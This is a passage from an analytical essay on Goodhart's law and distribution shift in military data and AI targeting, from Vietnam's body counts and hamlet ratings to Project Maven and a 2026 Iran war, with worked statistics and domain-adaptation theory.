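The regressional effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an army ranks 100 battalions by how much security each has brought to its district. The score M that headquarters sees is the true value G plus an error ε, which covers luck as well as mistakes in the reports:

M = G + ε

Let G and ε be independent, and let both follow a bell curve with mean zero and the same variance, so that a score of zero is average. Headquarters wants to know what true value to expect from a battalion that scores p. The battalion's value and error add up to p, so their expected values must do so as well:

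E[G | M = p] + E[ε | M = p] = p

The two terms must also be equal, because value and error have identical distributions and the score gives no hint which of them contributed more. Each is therefore half of the total:

E[G | M = p] = p/2

If the error varies more than the value does, the expected value is an even smaller share of the score. The general formula for bell curves is

E[G | M = p] = p × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ε))

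so an error with three times the variance of the value leaves only p/4.

Suppose true value and error both have a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer among the hundred battalions will score about 35 on average, but its true value will average only about 18. The battalion with the highest true value will average about 25, but headquarters cannot tell which one it is. Promoting the top scorer's commander is still better than choosing at random, which would give an average true value of zero. But if headquarters treats 35 as the battalion's true value, it will be disappointed, and when the score falls next year because his luck has changed, it may wrongly conclude that the commander has grown lazy.

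*Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome. Anyone who knows the two variances can use Bayes' theorem to correct the scores, which here means halving them. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so headquarters gets a better forecast and still promotes the same commander.

Errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous cause more trouble. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, higher scores go with lower true values among the top scorers. In that case, an extremely high score almost certainly comes from a mistake or fraud, though a fairly high one may well reflect merit.

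The calculation also assumes that the error is independent of the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment without that assumption. Dropping it seems more realistic for an army, where the commander of the worst district has the most reason to exaggerate.

### Counting the dead in Vietnam

American forces in Vietnam were not trying to conquer the North, and the South was already nominally under friendly control, so commanders could not judge progress by an advancing front line. They counted enemy dead instead, on the theory that the North Vietnamese army and the Viet Cong, the southern insurgents, would eventually lose men faster than they could replace them.

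Officers whose superiors wanted high figures inflated the body count, and soldiers included dead civilians in it. Pursuing a high count also damaged the larger aim of keeping South Vietnam's government in power. In *Sensing, Territory, Population*, Belcher argues that killing villagers indiscriminately to raise the count predictably failed to win their support for that government. By 1967, search-and-destroy missions and bombing had left about three million South Vietnamese homeless. Belcher also quotes David Marr, a former Marine intelligence officer, whose colonel wanted to know which village the enemy was in, how heavy their weapons were and what the weather would be the next day. The colonel did not care how the insurgents related to the villagers, and counting bodies did not require knowing this.

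In 1967 Alain Enthoven's systems analysis office at the Pentagon used data from the same war to show that attrition was failing. It examined records of firefights and found that the enemy had started most of them. The enemy could therefore fight less whenever its losses grew too heavy, and sending more American troops would not wear it down any faster than it allowed. This is a good argument against blaming measurement itself, because recording who started a firefight was no harder than counting the dead and was much more useful for judging the strategy. But the army went on counting bodies, so better data were not enough to change what commanders pursued.

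### Rating eleven thousand hamlets

By 1966 some officials in Washington also doubted the body count. That October Robert McNamara, the defense secretary and a former head of Ford, asked the CIA for a computer system that could measure progress in the countryside. Advisers' reports were sometimes hundreds of pages long, and hardly anyone read them. McNamara's staff also hoped numbers would be less affected by the advisers' prejudices and optimism. A team of three designed the Hamlet Evaluation System in two weeks, and it ran from 1967 to 1973.

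Belcher describes how the system worked. South Vietnam had 235 districts, each with an American military adviser. Every month the adviser and a Vietnamese counterpart were supposed to visit every hamlet in their district and fill in a worksheet for each. The country had 11,355 hamlets, so each adviser had about 48 to visit, or more than one a day. The worksheet had six categories: enemy military activity, enemy political activity, the strength of friendly forces, local administration, health and education, and economic development. Each category had three indicators, and the adviser graded all 18 from E (worst) to A (best). For example, a hamlet got an E for economic programmes if none had begun, and a C if basic ones were under way and people were interested. The system then averaged the 18 grades into one overall score.

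An average grade can hide insurgent control of a hamlet. If A counts as 5 and E as 1, a hamlet with nine As and nine Es gets the same 3 as a hamlet with Cs throughout. The first might have a new school and a thriving market while insurgents collect taxes there every night. One condition for an A was no incidents in or near the hamlet that month, which a quiet hamlet under insurgent control could also meet. The indicators for enemy political activity could correct this, but only if the adviser found out about that activity.

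Few advisers spoke much Vietnamese, so they depended on local officials for information. The back of the worksheet had boxes for comments on matters such as corruption and tax collection, but the first version of the system stored each hamlet's monthly record on a single 80-character punch card. Superiors also pressed advisers to show improvement in their districts, so an adviser who gave low grades was in effect reporting his own failure. The designers expected statistical analysis to counteract the temptation to inflate grades, but averaging cannot remove an optimism that most advisers share. Poor data led to major revisions of the system in 1969 and 1971. Belcher concludes that the Johnson administration's desire for a simple measure of progress misled officials and the public about the war.

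In the revised version, an algorithm combined the answers to 169 questions into a security rating from 1 to 5, and the US used the ratings to help decide which hamlets to bomb. *Nation building through foreign intervention*, by Dell and Querubin, used the way these ratings were rounded to estimate the effects of the bombing. The computer calculated each rating with decimals but printed it as a whole number. A hamlet at 2.49 was almost exactly as secure as one at 2.51, but it was printed as a 2 instead of a 3, which made the Air Force more likely to bomb it. Any large difference that later appeared between such hamlets was therefore probably due to the bombing. Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' activity and weakened local government, so the US was making its least secure hamlets even less secure.

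Other scholars had already used the ratings to reach a similar conclusion. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas examined hamlets that the US bombed in September 1969 and judged the bombing ineffective (Cornell Daily Sun, 2011). *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* found that killings of civilians varied with each side's control of territory as existing theories predicted, which would be surprising if the ratings were worthless.

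The same ratings misled officials during the war and were useful to scholars afterwards, which makes sense if the scholars compared hamlets with one another while officials wanted a national figure. If every adviser had added half a point to every rating, the national average would have been half a point too high, but comparisons between hamlets would have been unaffected. In practice some advisers exaggerated more than others, so the comparisons suffered too, but probably less. The Hamlet Evaluation System is therefore better evidence that a measure can be good enough for research yet unsafe for judging the people who supply the ratings than it is evidence that war cannot be measured, for which it is weak.

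### Ghost soldiers in Mosul

A much simpler measure, the number of soldiers on the roll, misled American commanders in Iraq. When Islamic State fighters advanced on Mosul in 2014, US Central Command believed that Iraqi forces would repel an attack by a few thousand men. CEPA notes that the Iraqi figures included "ghost soldiers", who received half their salaries in return for staying away from duty. When an army pays its units by the number of names on the roll, officers have a reason to keep absent men on it, much as the reward for cobras gave people a reason to breed them.

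An unannounced headcount could have exposed the ghost soldiers, and comparing the rolls with the amount of food the units ate might have done so too. CEPA doesn't estimate how much the inflated rolls contributed to the city's fall. The misjudgement didn't require AI, but the case supports a warning about feeding such figures to a model.

### Westmoreland's battlefield

In Just Security's paraphrase, General William Westmoreland, who had led American forces in Vietnam during the years of the body count, predicted in 1969 that data systems would cover the battlefield. An army would be able to find a target, fire at it and assess the damage almost instantly, with little human intervention. Just Security compares this future to cold fusion, which always seems to be about to arrive.

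Barrett-Taylor and Wilde object more to the idea that a faster, more precise army will win than to the forecast's accuracy. They borrow the military historian Martin van Creveld's distinction between efficiency (saving time and labour) and efficacy (achieving an objective in war). Van Creveld thought the two can conflict. Shops had a similar problem with self-checkout machines, which saved them cashiers' wages but cost them more in theft, repairs and annoyed customers.

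Precision weapons made up 8 per cent of American munitions in the Gulf War of 1991 and 68 per cent in the Iraq War of 2003. Yet precision strikes in 2003 failed to kill the senior Iraqi leaders they targeted and killed more than 100 bystanders. Years of targeting insurgents in Afghanistan did not stop the Taliban from retaking the country. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde suspect that armies keep relying on precision targeting partly because whoever runs the process has influence over budgets and plans, whether or not the strikes help win the war.

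These examples show that efficient targeting is not enough to win a war, which few generals would deny, but they don't establish van Creveld's stronger claim that efficiency makes winning harder. That would require evidence that an army gave up something useful in order to strike faster. The article's main candidate is the Human Terrain Teams, whose value is uncertain.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

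The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 came much closer to Westmoreland's battlefield. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, and had struck 13,000 within a month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, built on Palantir's software, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. A count of targets struck gives a missile store the same weight as a girls' school, such as the one hit in Minab on the first day.

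Israel National News' *CENTCOM chief* reproduces a fourth-week update from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command. He said the objective was to eliminate Iran's ability "to project power in meaningful ways outside its borders". As evidence of progress, he said US forces had just hit their 10,000th target, destroyed 92 per cent of Iran's largest naval vessels, and damaged or destroyed over two-thirds of its missile, drone and naval production sites and shipyards. He also said Iran was launching over 90 per cent fewer missiles and drones.

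Some of these figures are much better proxies than others. The number of targets measures how hard the Americans were working, whereas the fall in launches comes close to the objective itself. But launches can fall because Iran has lost its launchers or because it is saving its missiles, and the two explanations have very different implications for the following months.

In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that included a ceasefire, but in July American forces bombed the area around the Strait of Hormuz for two weeks. Cooper then told the White House that the designated targets were "mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report cited in Güngör (2026), *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets*. He seems to have meant the list for those two weeks, though O'Connor treats the remark as a sign of diminishing returns for the whole war. Mail.ru's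 *Глава CENTCOM обозначил дальнейшие шаги по ударам по Ирану* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that about 20 per cent of the war's original targets were still intact.

Cooper's advice also suggests that commanders were not pursuing strikes for their own sake. He recommended a pause because he thought that the campaign had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships and that further bombing would achieve nothing without a return to full-scale war. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) reports that a shortage of interceptor missiles and talks led by Oman also influenced President Trump's decision to stop.

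O'Connor reports that in late November Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the strait, which was effectively under blockade. By Cooper's definition of the objective, the war had failed, or at least had not yet succeeded.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the US military uses its targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not address whether more strikes will bring victory. He thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised by the result. If he is right, the number of strikes became the goal because the software made it easy to increase, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

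Cooper's March briefing fits this diagnosis, since he put the number of targets first. But a general's public statement is poor evidence of what leaders privately believed, and the outcome has other plausible causes. In Zeteo's *Why Trump's Iran War Was 'Doomed From the Very Start'*, an anonymous senior official says the administration went to war with "no real mission". If so, no choice of targets could have succeeded, though a rising count would have been a tempting substitute for a settled aim. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees the outcome as another failure of strategic air power, with or without AI. Assessments of the Second World War support him, suggesting that bombing would not have defeated Germany without the ground campaign. O'Connor himself compares Cooper's shortage of targets to remarks American leaders made during the wars in Korea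 and Afghanistan, long before Maven.

Former officials also told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed their tasks as programmed. This is compatible with Feldstein's diagnosis, because a system can do exactly what its users ask and still produce the wrong thing in large quantities. Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* similarly distinguishes operations from strategy, though he relies on a diplomat's impression and does not know how far anyone used AI to plan the war.

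A better test would compare what happened after strikes on different kinds of target. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", no matter who or what made the decision. An army that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot know whether its tools make things better or worse. During the Vietnam War, the US collected enough data to learn that bombing was making hamlets less secure, but more than forty years passed before Dell and Querubin made the comparison.

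## When the world differs from the training data

The US military began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage automatically, and much of its early footage came from the Middle East. Once the software worked well enough in the desert, the military tried it in the Philippines. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or less there, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. The software failed because the pictures were unlike those in its training data, not because people were gaming a measure.

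Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. The second premise of the argument against datafication is that models fail when such a difference arises. But some differences do little harm, and engineers can correct for others if they know what has changed.

### What can change

Let x again be the input, here a picture, and y the correct answer, such as "tank". The distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of each combination of picture and answer. There are two ways to split it:

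p(x,y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

p(x,y) = p(y) × p(x|y)

In the first line, p(x) is how common a picture is, and p(y|x) is the probability of an answer given that picture. In the second, p(y) is how common an answer is, and p(x|y) is how common a picture is among cases with that answer. Researchers name the main types of shift after the term that changes.

| Type of shift | What changes | Military example | Civil example |
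|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p(x), while p(y\|x) stays the same | An army moves a tank recogniser from the desert to a forest | A highway agency applies a model of young bridges to a district full of old ones |
| Label | p(y), while p(x\|y) stays the same | An invasion makes enemy vehicles much more common on a road | An epidemic raises the share of patients with flu, whose symptoms are the same as before |
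| Concept | p(y\|x) | An enemy starts moving ammunition in civilian lorries | Parliament changes who qualifies for a benefit, so the same form now deserves a different answer |

War can cause several kinds of shift in the data at once. In Ukraine, snow changed how images looked, and the invasion made tanks common. Many of those tanks were soon destroyed, so a shape that used to indicate a target often indicated a wreck. Using a model can also cause a shift, for instance when an enemy learns what the software detects.

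A change in the world can also make an old record wrong. The school in Minab that an American missile hit during the war with Iran once stood inside a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. A target list compiled before then and never updated would still mark the school as part of the base. That would be a failure of record keeping, whether or not a model had used the list.

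### One detector on two roads

Suppose a roadside detector raises an alarm for 90 per cent of the military lorries that pass it (its sensitivity) and a false alarm for 5 per cent of other vehicles. Near the front, one vehicle in five is a military lorry. Out of 1,000 vehicles there, the 200 military lorries set off 180 alarms and the other 800 vehicles set off 40. So 180 of the 220 alarms, or 82 per cent, are correct.

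On a quiet road far from the front, only one vehicle in a hundred is military. Out of 10,000 vehicles, 100 are military and set off 90 alarms, but the other 9,900 set off 495. Now only 90 of 585 alarms are right, or 15 per cent. If r is the base rate, meaning the share of vehicles that are military, then

P(military | alarm) = 0.9r / (0.9r + 0.05(1 − r))

As with the rare bridge failures, overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. The same detector classifies 94 per cent of vehicles correctly near the front and about 95 per cent on the quiet road, even though its alarms on the quiet road are nearly useless.

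This kind of shift can also help a system. When war breaks out and military lorries fill the roads, each alarm is more likely to be correct, even though the software has not changed. A human sentry with the same error rates would have the same problem on the quiet road, because the problem comes more from the rarity of the events than from the use of machines.

Checking the 585 flagged vehicles with a second, independent sensor can help. If it has the same error rates, it will confirm 81 of the 90 military lorries and about 25 of the 495 other vehicles, so 77 per cent of the confirmed alarms will be right. But two cameras in the same fog are not independent, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

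### Making some examples count for more

Engineers can correct for covariate shift by importance weighting, which gives more influence to the training examples that will be more common in use. Call the setting of the training data the source and the setting where the system will work the target. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Suppose an army has 1,000 training pictures, 800 from deserts and 200 from forests, but expects to fight half the time in each. Each desert picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each forest picture gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, so each group has a total weight of 500. If the software gets 5 per cent of desert pictures and 20 per cent of forest pictures wrong, its unweighted error is 8 per cent, but its weighted error is 12.5 per cent, which is what the army should expect. Training the software to reduce the weighted error also gives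 mistakes on forest pictures more influence on what it learns.

The method assumes that a given picture has the same correct answer in both settings. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) explains that, under this assumption, there is a limit on how much worse the weighted model can be than the best model for the target. The limit depends on how much the two distributions differ, how many source examples there are and how complex the model is.

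Importance weighting fails if the army has no pictures of snow, because p_source(x) is then zero, the weight is undefined, and there are no pictures to apply it to. Having a few helps only a little. If two of the 1,000 pictures show snow and the army expects to spend half its time in it, each of the two gets a weight of 250, and half of the software's training depends on those two pictures.

The same review describes a guarantee for targets that lie partly outside the source data, but it depends on assuming that the model makes few errors there. An army could not use this guarantee to find out whether its software works in snow, because it would have to assume that the software does.

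### A ceiling on the error

A well-known result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limits how badly a model can do when it moves from one setting to another. Their example is a spam filter that a company has trained on many people's email and now gives to a new user. For any model h,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S,T) + λ

The left side is the model's error in the target. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is its error in the source, which a held-out test can estimate.

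The second term measures the distance between the two settings by comparing models of one type, such as a given neural network with every possible choice of weights. Each pair of models disagrees at some rate in each setting. The term is half the distance, and it equals the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. If one pair disagrees on 2 per cent of desert pictures and 42 per cent of snowy ones, and no pair has a larger difference, the term is 40 percentage points.

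The third term, λ, is the error of the best joint model, the single model with the lowest total error across both settings. If it errs on 4 per cent of desert pictures and 8 per cent of snowy ones, λ is 12 points. A trained model with a 5 per cent error in the desert then has an error of at most 5 + 40 + 12, or 57 per cent, in the snow.

The proof is short. In the snow, the trained model can be wrong only where the best joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in the snow at most ½d more often than in the desert, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates to ½d gives the three terms. The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty in estimating the distance from a limited number of pictures, and this term shrinks as the number of pictures grows.

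A ceiling of 57 per cent is the highest error rate the software could have, and the actual rate may be lower. For a large neural network, the ceiling can rise to 100 per cent, which rules out nothing, because versions of the network can agree throughout the desert and disagree throughout the snow. The particular version an army has trained may still work well. The theorem therefore shows what someone would need to know to be sure that a model won't fail outside its data, but it doesn't prove that models do fail there.

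The third term is the more serious obstacle. If λ is large, no model of that type does well in both settings, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the source alone is then hopeless. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that λ can be large even when the distance between the inputs is zero. The ammunition in civilian lorries is an example, because the pictures are the same and only the correct answer has changed. Estimating λ requires some labelled examples from the target, which an army will not have before a war. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) states more generally that guarantees are possible only if one restricts how the two settings may differ.

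### Right in testing for the wrong reasons

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If every tank in the training photographs has left tracks in the sand, the model may learn to detect the tracks instead of the tank. Two models can agree on images from the desert and disagree on images from the snow because they have learned different regularities.

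Machine learning lecturers have long told a story about a network that the US Army trained to spot tanks but that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. It is probably a legend, since nobody has traced it to an actual experiment. In a real case documented in 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that the networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. The networks could also tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common among the X-rays from one hospital than from the others, so recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis. This shortcut would improve the networks' scores on held-out X-rays from the same hospitals.

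Underspecification is the related problem that many different models can fit the same data equally well. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed this in 2020 by training the same design on the same data several times, changing only the random starting weights. The models had almost the same error on held-out data but differed noticeably on harder tests, such as eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training set. Many possible recognisers could have a 5 per cent error on held-out data, so an army that buys one cannot tell from that figure whether it will work in snow.

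Testers can find out by trying the model on snowy pictures, but only if they think to test for snow. They can also train several copies and see whether the copies disagree on new pictures, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. But agreement is weak evidence, since all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

### Counting flu from searches

Google Flu Trends was for years the standard example of what big data could do, and later of how it could go wrong. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. It used people's searches to produce the figure faster than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could report it. To build it, engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points. With so many terms, some were bound to match by coincidence, and the engineers had to remove terms about high school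 basketball, which has the same season as flu.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) describes the failure of Google Flu Trends. The system missed the 2009 swine flu, which arrived out of season. After Google revised it, the system overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and early in 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. One likely cause was that Google had changed its search engine to suggest further searches, so a given number of flu searches no longer indicated the same amount of flu.

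A simple projection from the CDC's reports of a few weeks earlier did better than Google's system. But Lazer and colleagues found that combining the two did better still, so the searches contained useful information. Google could have kept its system accurate by regularly correcting it against the official figures. It stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

In 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS, a collection of ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice. In one of them, a model that looks for tumours in images of tissue was right about 93 per cent of the time on new images from the hospitals in its training data, and about 70 per cent of the time on images from another hospital. Training methods designed to cope with such differences mostly did no better than ordinary training. Later models have done better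 on several of the datasets, but the original results showed how much a held-out test could overstate a model's performance after an ordinary change in the data.

### Maven in the bushes and the snow

Maven's first combat trials, in Somalia, produced figures that seem to conflict. A week into the trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that the software's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true if the first figure is the share of objects the software found and the second is the share of its detections that were wrong. The detector on the quiet road, for example, found 90 per cent of the military lorries, but most of its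 alarms were false.

The analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the software. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that it assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off. The analysts started using it again after a specialist came to work alongside them, and during a raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen.

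York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results*, cites Bloomberg figures that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. The article gives no figure for soldiers in snow, who presumably also did worse, so we can't tell how much of the drop was specific to the software.

For a long time, the Maven team had no baseline for human performance, Manson told The Wire China. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, because software can search far more territory than people can and leave them to check what it finds. If a soldier has time to examine 100 pictures of tanks and the software examines 1,000, then at the reported rates the soldier will find 84 tanks and the software 600. The software will probably also raise many false alarms, and whether the soldier has time to check them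 depends on how common tanks are in the area.

Maven's worst reported results came early in the war in Ukraine. The software couldn't recognise tanks or objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one whose turret had blown off, so it was useless for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Americans then moved satellites, collected pictures of the Russian columns on the road to Kyiv and gave them to the software's suppliers. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss how officers called Microsoft and Amazon to have models retrained overnight.

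The scores recovered, and Kraus writes that by May 2022, three months into the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets, with 267 sent on its busiest day. The collapse fits the premise that models fail outside their training data, but such failures may be temporary if engineers can collect new data and retrain the models. All these figures come from reporters with sources inside a secretive programme, and the older ones are weak evidence about the software that armies use now.

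### What broad training can cover

Engineers now often start with a model already trained on a very large and varied dataset, then adapt it to their task. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, CLIP was right about 76 per cent of the time, the same as an older network trained on ImageNet itself. When researchers replaced the photographs with sketches of the same kinds of object, the older network's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, but CLIP's fell only to about 60 per cent.

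CLIP may do well on sketches because broad training taught it what a dog is, whether photographed or drawn, or because the internet is full of sketches and its training data already included them. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025). They trained models like CLIP on a large collection from which they had removed drawings, paintings and similar images, and found that much of the advantage on such pictures disappeared. The distinction hardly matters to people who just want a system that works, but if the researchers are right, broad training helps most where the internet has examples.

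The internet has many photographs of tanks but far fewer infrared or radar images of Chinese missile launchers. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, armed forces may have a lot of one kind of data, such as overhead imagery, but very little of other kinds, because they didn't need those in their recent wars.

American forces began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships and train software on them. By 2025 the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officers demonstrated it to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". Some of the problems she reports could not be solved with more data about ships. On a small boat with a single camera, a splash of seawater on the lens could interrupt tracking. Automatic target recognition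 on drones had not succeeded, partly because deliveries were late and the software was difficult to fit to many types of drone.

Large language models can handle some changes without new training examples. If an intelligence officer learns that the enemy has begun to carry ammunition in bread vans, she can add this to a language model's prompt in one sentence, whereas an older image classifier would need hundreds of labelled pictures. This is an advance in dealing with concept shift, but it works only if someone has already discovered the change.

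### Noticing the change

Ben-David and colleagues' theory also provides a way to detect some shifts. Engineers mix old pictures with new ones and train a second model to tell which is which. If it can do no better than guess, the two sets are alike as far as that type of model can tell. A simplified version of the distance follows from its errors:

d = 2 × (1 − error on old pictures − error on new pictures)

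If the second model can only guess, it is wrong half the time on each set, and d is 0. If it is wrong on 10 per cent of each set, d is 1.6, and if it makes no mistakes, d is 2, the maximum. Nobody needs to know what the pictures show, so an army could run this check within hours of arriving somewhere new.

The check will also react to harmless differences, such as a new camera that prints the time in a corner. It will miss the bread vans, because they look the same whether they carry bread or ammunition. Someone has to open a van, or see one explode, to learn that the correct answer has changed.

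A model's confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. The Air Force trained an experimental program to find a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at an angle. It then tested the program on data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but Major General Daniel Simpson said "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data and didn't think the Air Force should give up on such software. Later methods can make confidence figures more accurate, but they usually rely on held-out examples, which also stop being representative when the setting changes.

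Comparing predictions with outcomes is more reliable, but it becomes less useful the longer the outcomes take to arrive. The CDC's figures revealed errors in Google Flu Trends within weeks. A highway agency may wait years to learn which bridges fail, and an army may never learn what was in a building it destroyed.

### Data for a war that has not happened

Local conflicts break out often enough for forecasters to test their models on them. The United States and China have never fought a war in the age of satellites and drones, so there is no data from such a war for training or testing.

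The usual advice, to train on representative data, helps little here. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the idea to the statistician Anders Kiaer, who in the 1890s proposed studying an "approximate miniature" of a population instead of counting everyone. They point out that no sample can match a population in every respect. The statistician Margaret Hogg answered that only random selection lets one infer from what one has checked to what one cannot check. But nobody can draw a random sample from a future war, and the available data cover only wars that happened to occur.

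Armies can fill some of the gap with simulated data. If developers know the shape of a missile launcher, they can generate pictures of it from every angle, in any weather and half hidden under a net. Light behaves the same way everywhere, so these pictures contain real information about views that no camera has recorded. They might well have helped the Air Force's program handle the view from above. But generated pictures differ from real ones in small ways that can mislead a model, so developers still need some real pictures for testing. They also have to guess the launcher's shape if they have never had a good look at it.

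Simulating how people behave is much harder. Suppose a simulated army surrenders once it has lost 30 per cent of its soldiers. Analysts can run the simulation a million times and learn precisely what follows from that assumption. But none of the runs is evidence that 30 per cent is correct, and a model trained on the results will learn the designers' opinion about when armies surrender.

People also misjudge the will to fight. In Manson's account, the United States badly misjudged it in Afghanistan before withdrawing, and Russia did not sufficiently assess it in Ukraine. Both countries had experienced analysts. The lack of data is therefore a reason to distrust confident forecasts of the next war from any source. It is a reason to trust people more than models only if people can draw on knowledge that models lack, such as conversations with the soldiers who would have to fight.

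Simulations are more useful for finding the weaknesses in a plan than for predicting what will happen. Analysts can change the surrender point from 30 per cent to 10 or 60 and see whether the plan still works. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, propose something similar for whole command systems. They fear that AI will make command faster but more fragile, because a system may fail to recognise an unexpected event and keep recommending decisions at high speed. They propose deliberately exposing the system to small shocks, in experiments and simulated scenarios, so that it learns from them. This would probably help with surprises that resemble the rehearsed ones. As they acknowledge, though, a system can learn from a shock only if it survives it, and designers cannot rehearse an event they have not imagined.

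### New puzzles and overnight retraining

The evidence no longer supports the strict premise that a trained system is helpless in any situation it hasn't met. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for comparing models, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

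That is remarkable progress in six months, and it shows that the March score did not mark a permanent limit. The two September scores differed even though the model was the same, so an army that buys such a model should test the whole product, including the software around it.

Even so, the novelty in these games is of a kind that favours the model. The rules stay the same while the player is learning them, and each move has an immediate result on the screen. A commander may wait weeks to learn whether a strike changed the enemy's plans, and the enemy may have changed them for another reason. A high score shows that a model can investigate an unfamiliar system when doing so is easy, which is useful for computer networks and perhaps for logistics. It is weaker evidence that the model could cope with a first encounter with an opponent who hides his moves.

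Retraining is a more practical reply, and there is theory behind it as well as the experience in Ukraine. Ben-David and colleagues consider a developer who has many labelled examples from the source and a few from the target, and who trains a model to reduce a mixture of its errors on the two:

α × (target error) + (1 − α) × (source error)

A higher α gives the new examples more influence. The difference between this mixture and the model's true error in the target is at most (1 − α) × (½d + λ). In the desert and snow example, ½d + λ is 52 points, so setting α to 0.75 reduces the maximum difference to 13 points. However, the model then depends heavily on a few new pictures, which may be unusual. In the paper's tests on product reviews, an intermediate α worked better than using either set alone or giving every example equal weight.

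A few hundred labelled pictures from the right place can be more useful than a very large archive from the wrong one, but somebody has to collect and label them after the fighting starts. During the war in Ukraine, American officers who were not in the fighting did this while Ukrainian soldiers held the front. Targets did not flow regularly until May 2022, although retraining was not the only cause of the delay. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, hopes that masses of drones and other uncrewed craft could hold off an invasion of Taiwan for a month. If their software fails on the first day, as Maven's did, engineers will have to fix it much faster than they did in 2022.

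## When the people measured respond

Engineers could retrain Maven on pictures of snow because snow doesn't change in response to what the software learns. But people may change their behavior once they discover or guess how someone is using data about them. The third premise of the argument against datafication is that such changes are a common reason why the world stops matching the data in government and war.

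In a 1976 paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to compare policies. Economists had fitted these models to past behaviour, which depended on the policies people expected at the time. A new policy gives people a reason to behave differently, so the model may no longer apply. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

One of his examples was inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when prices rise as fast as people expected, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand and hire more workers. If u is unemployment, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation, then

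u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

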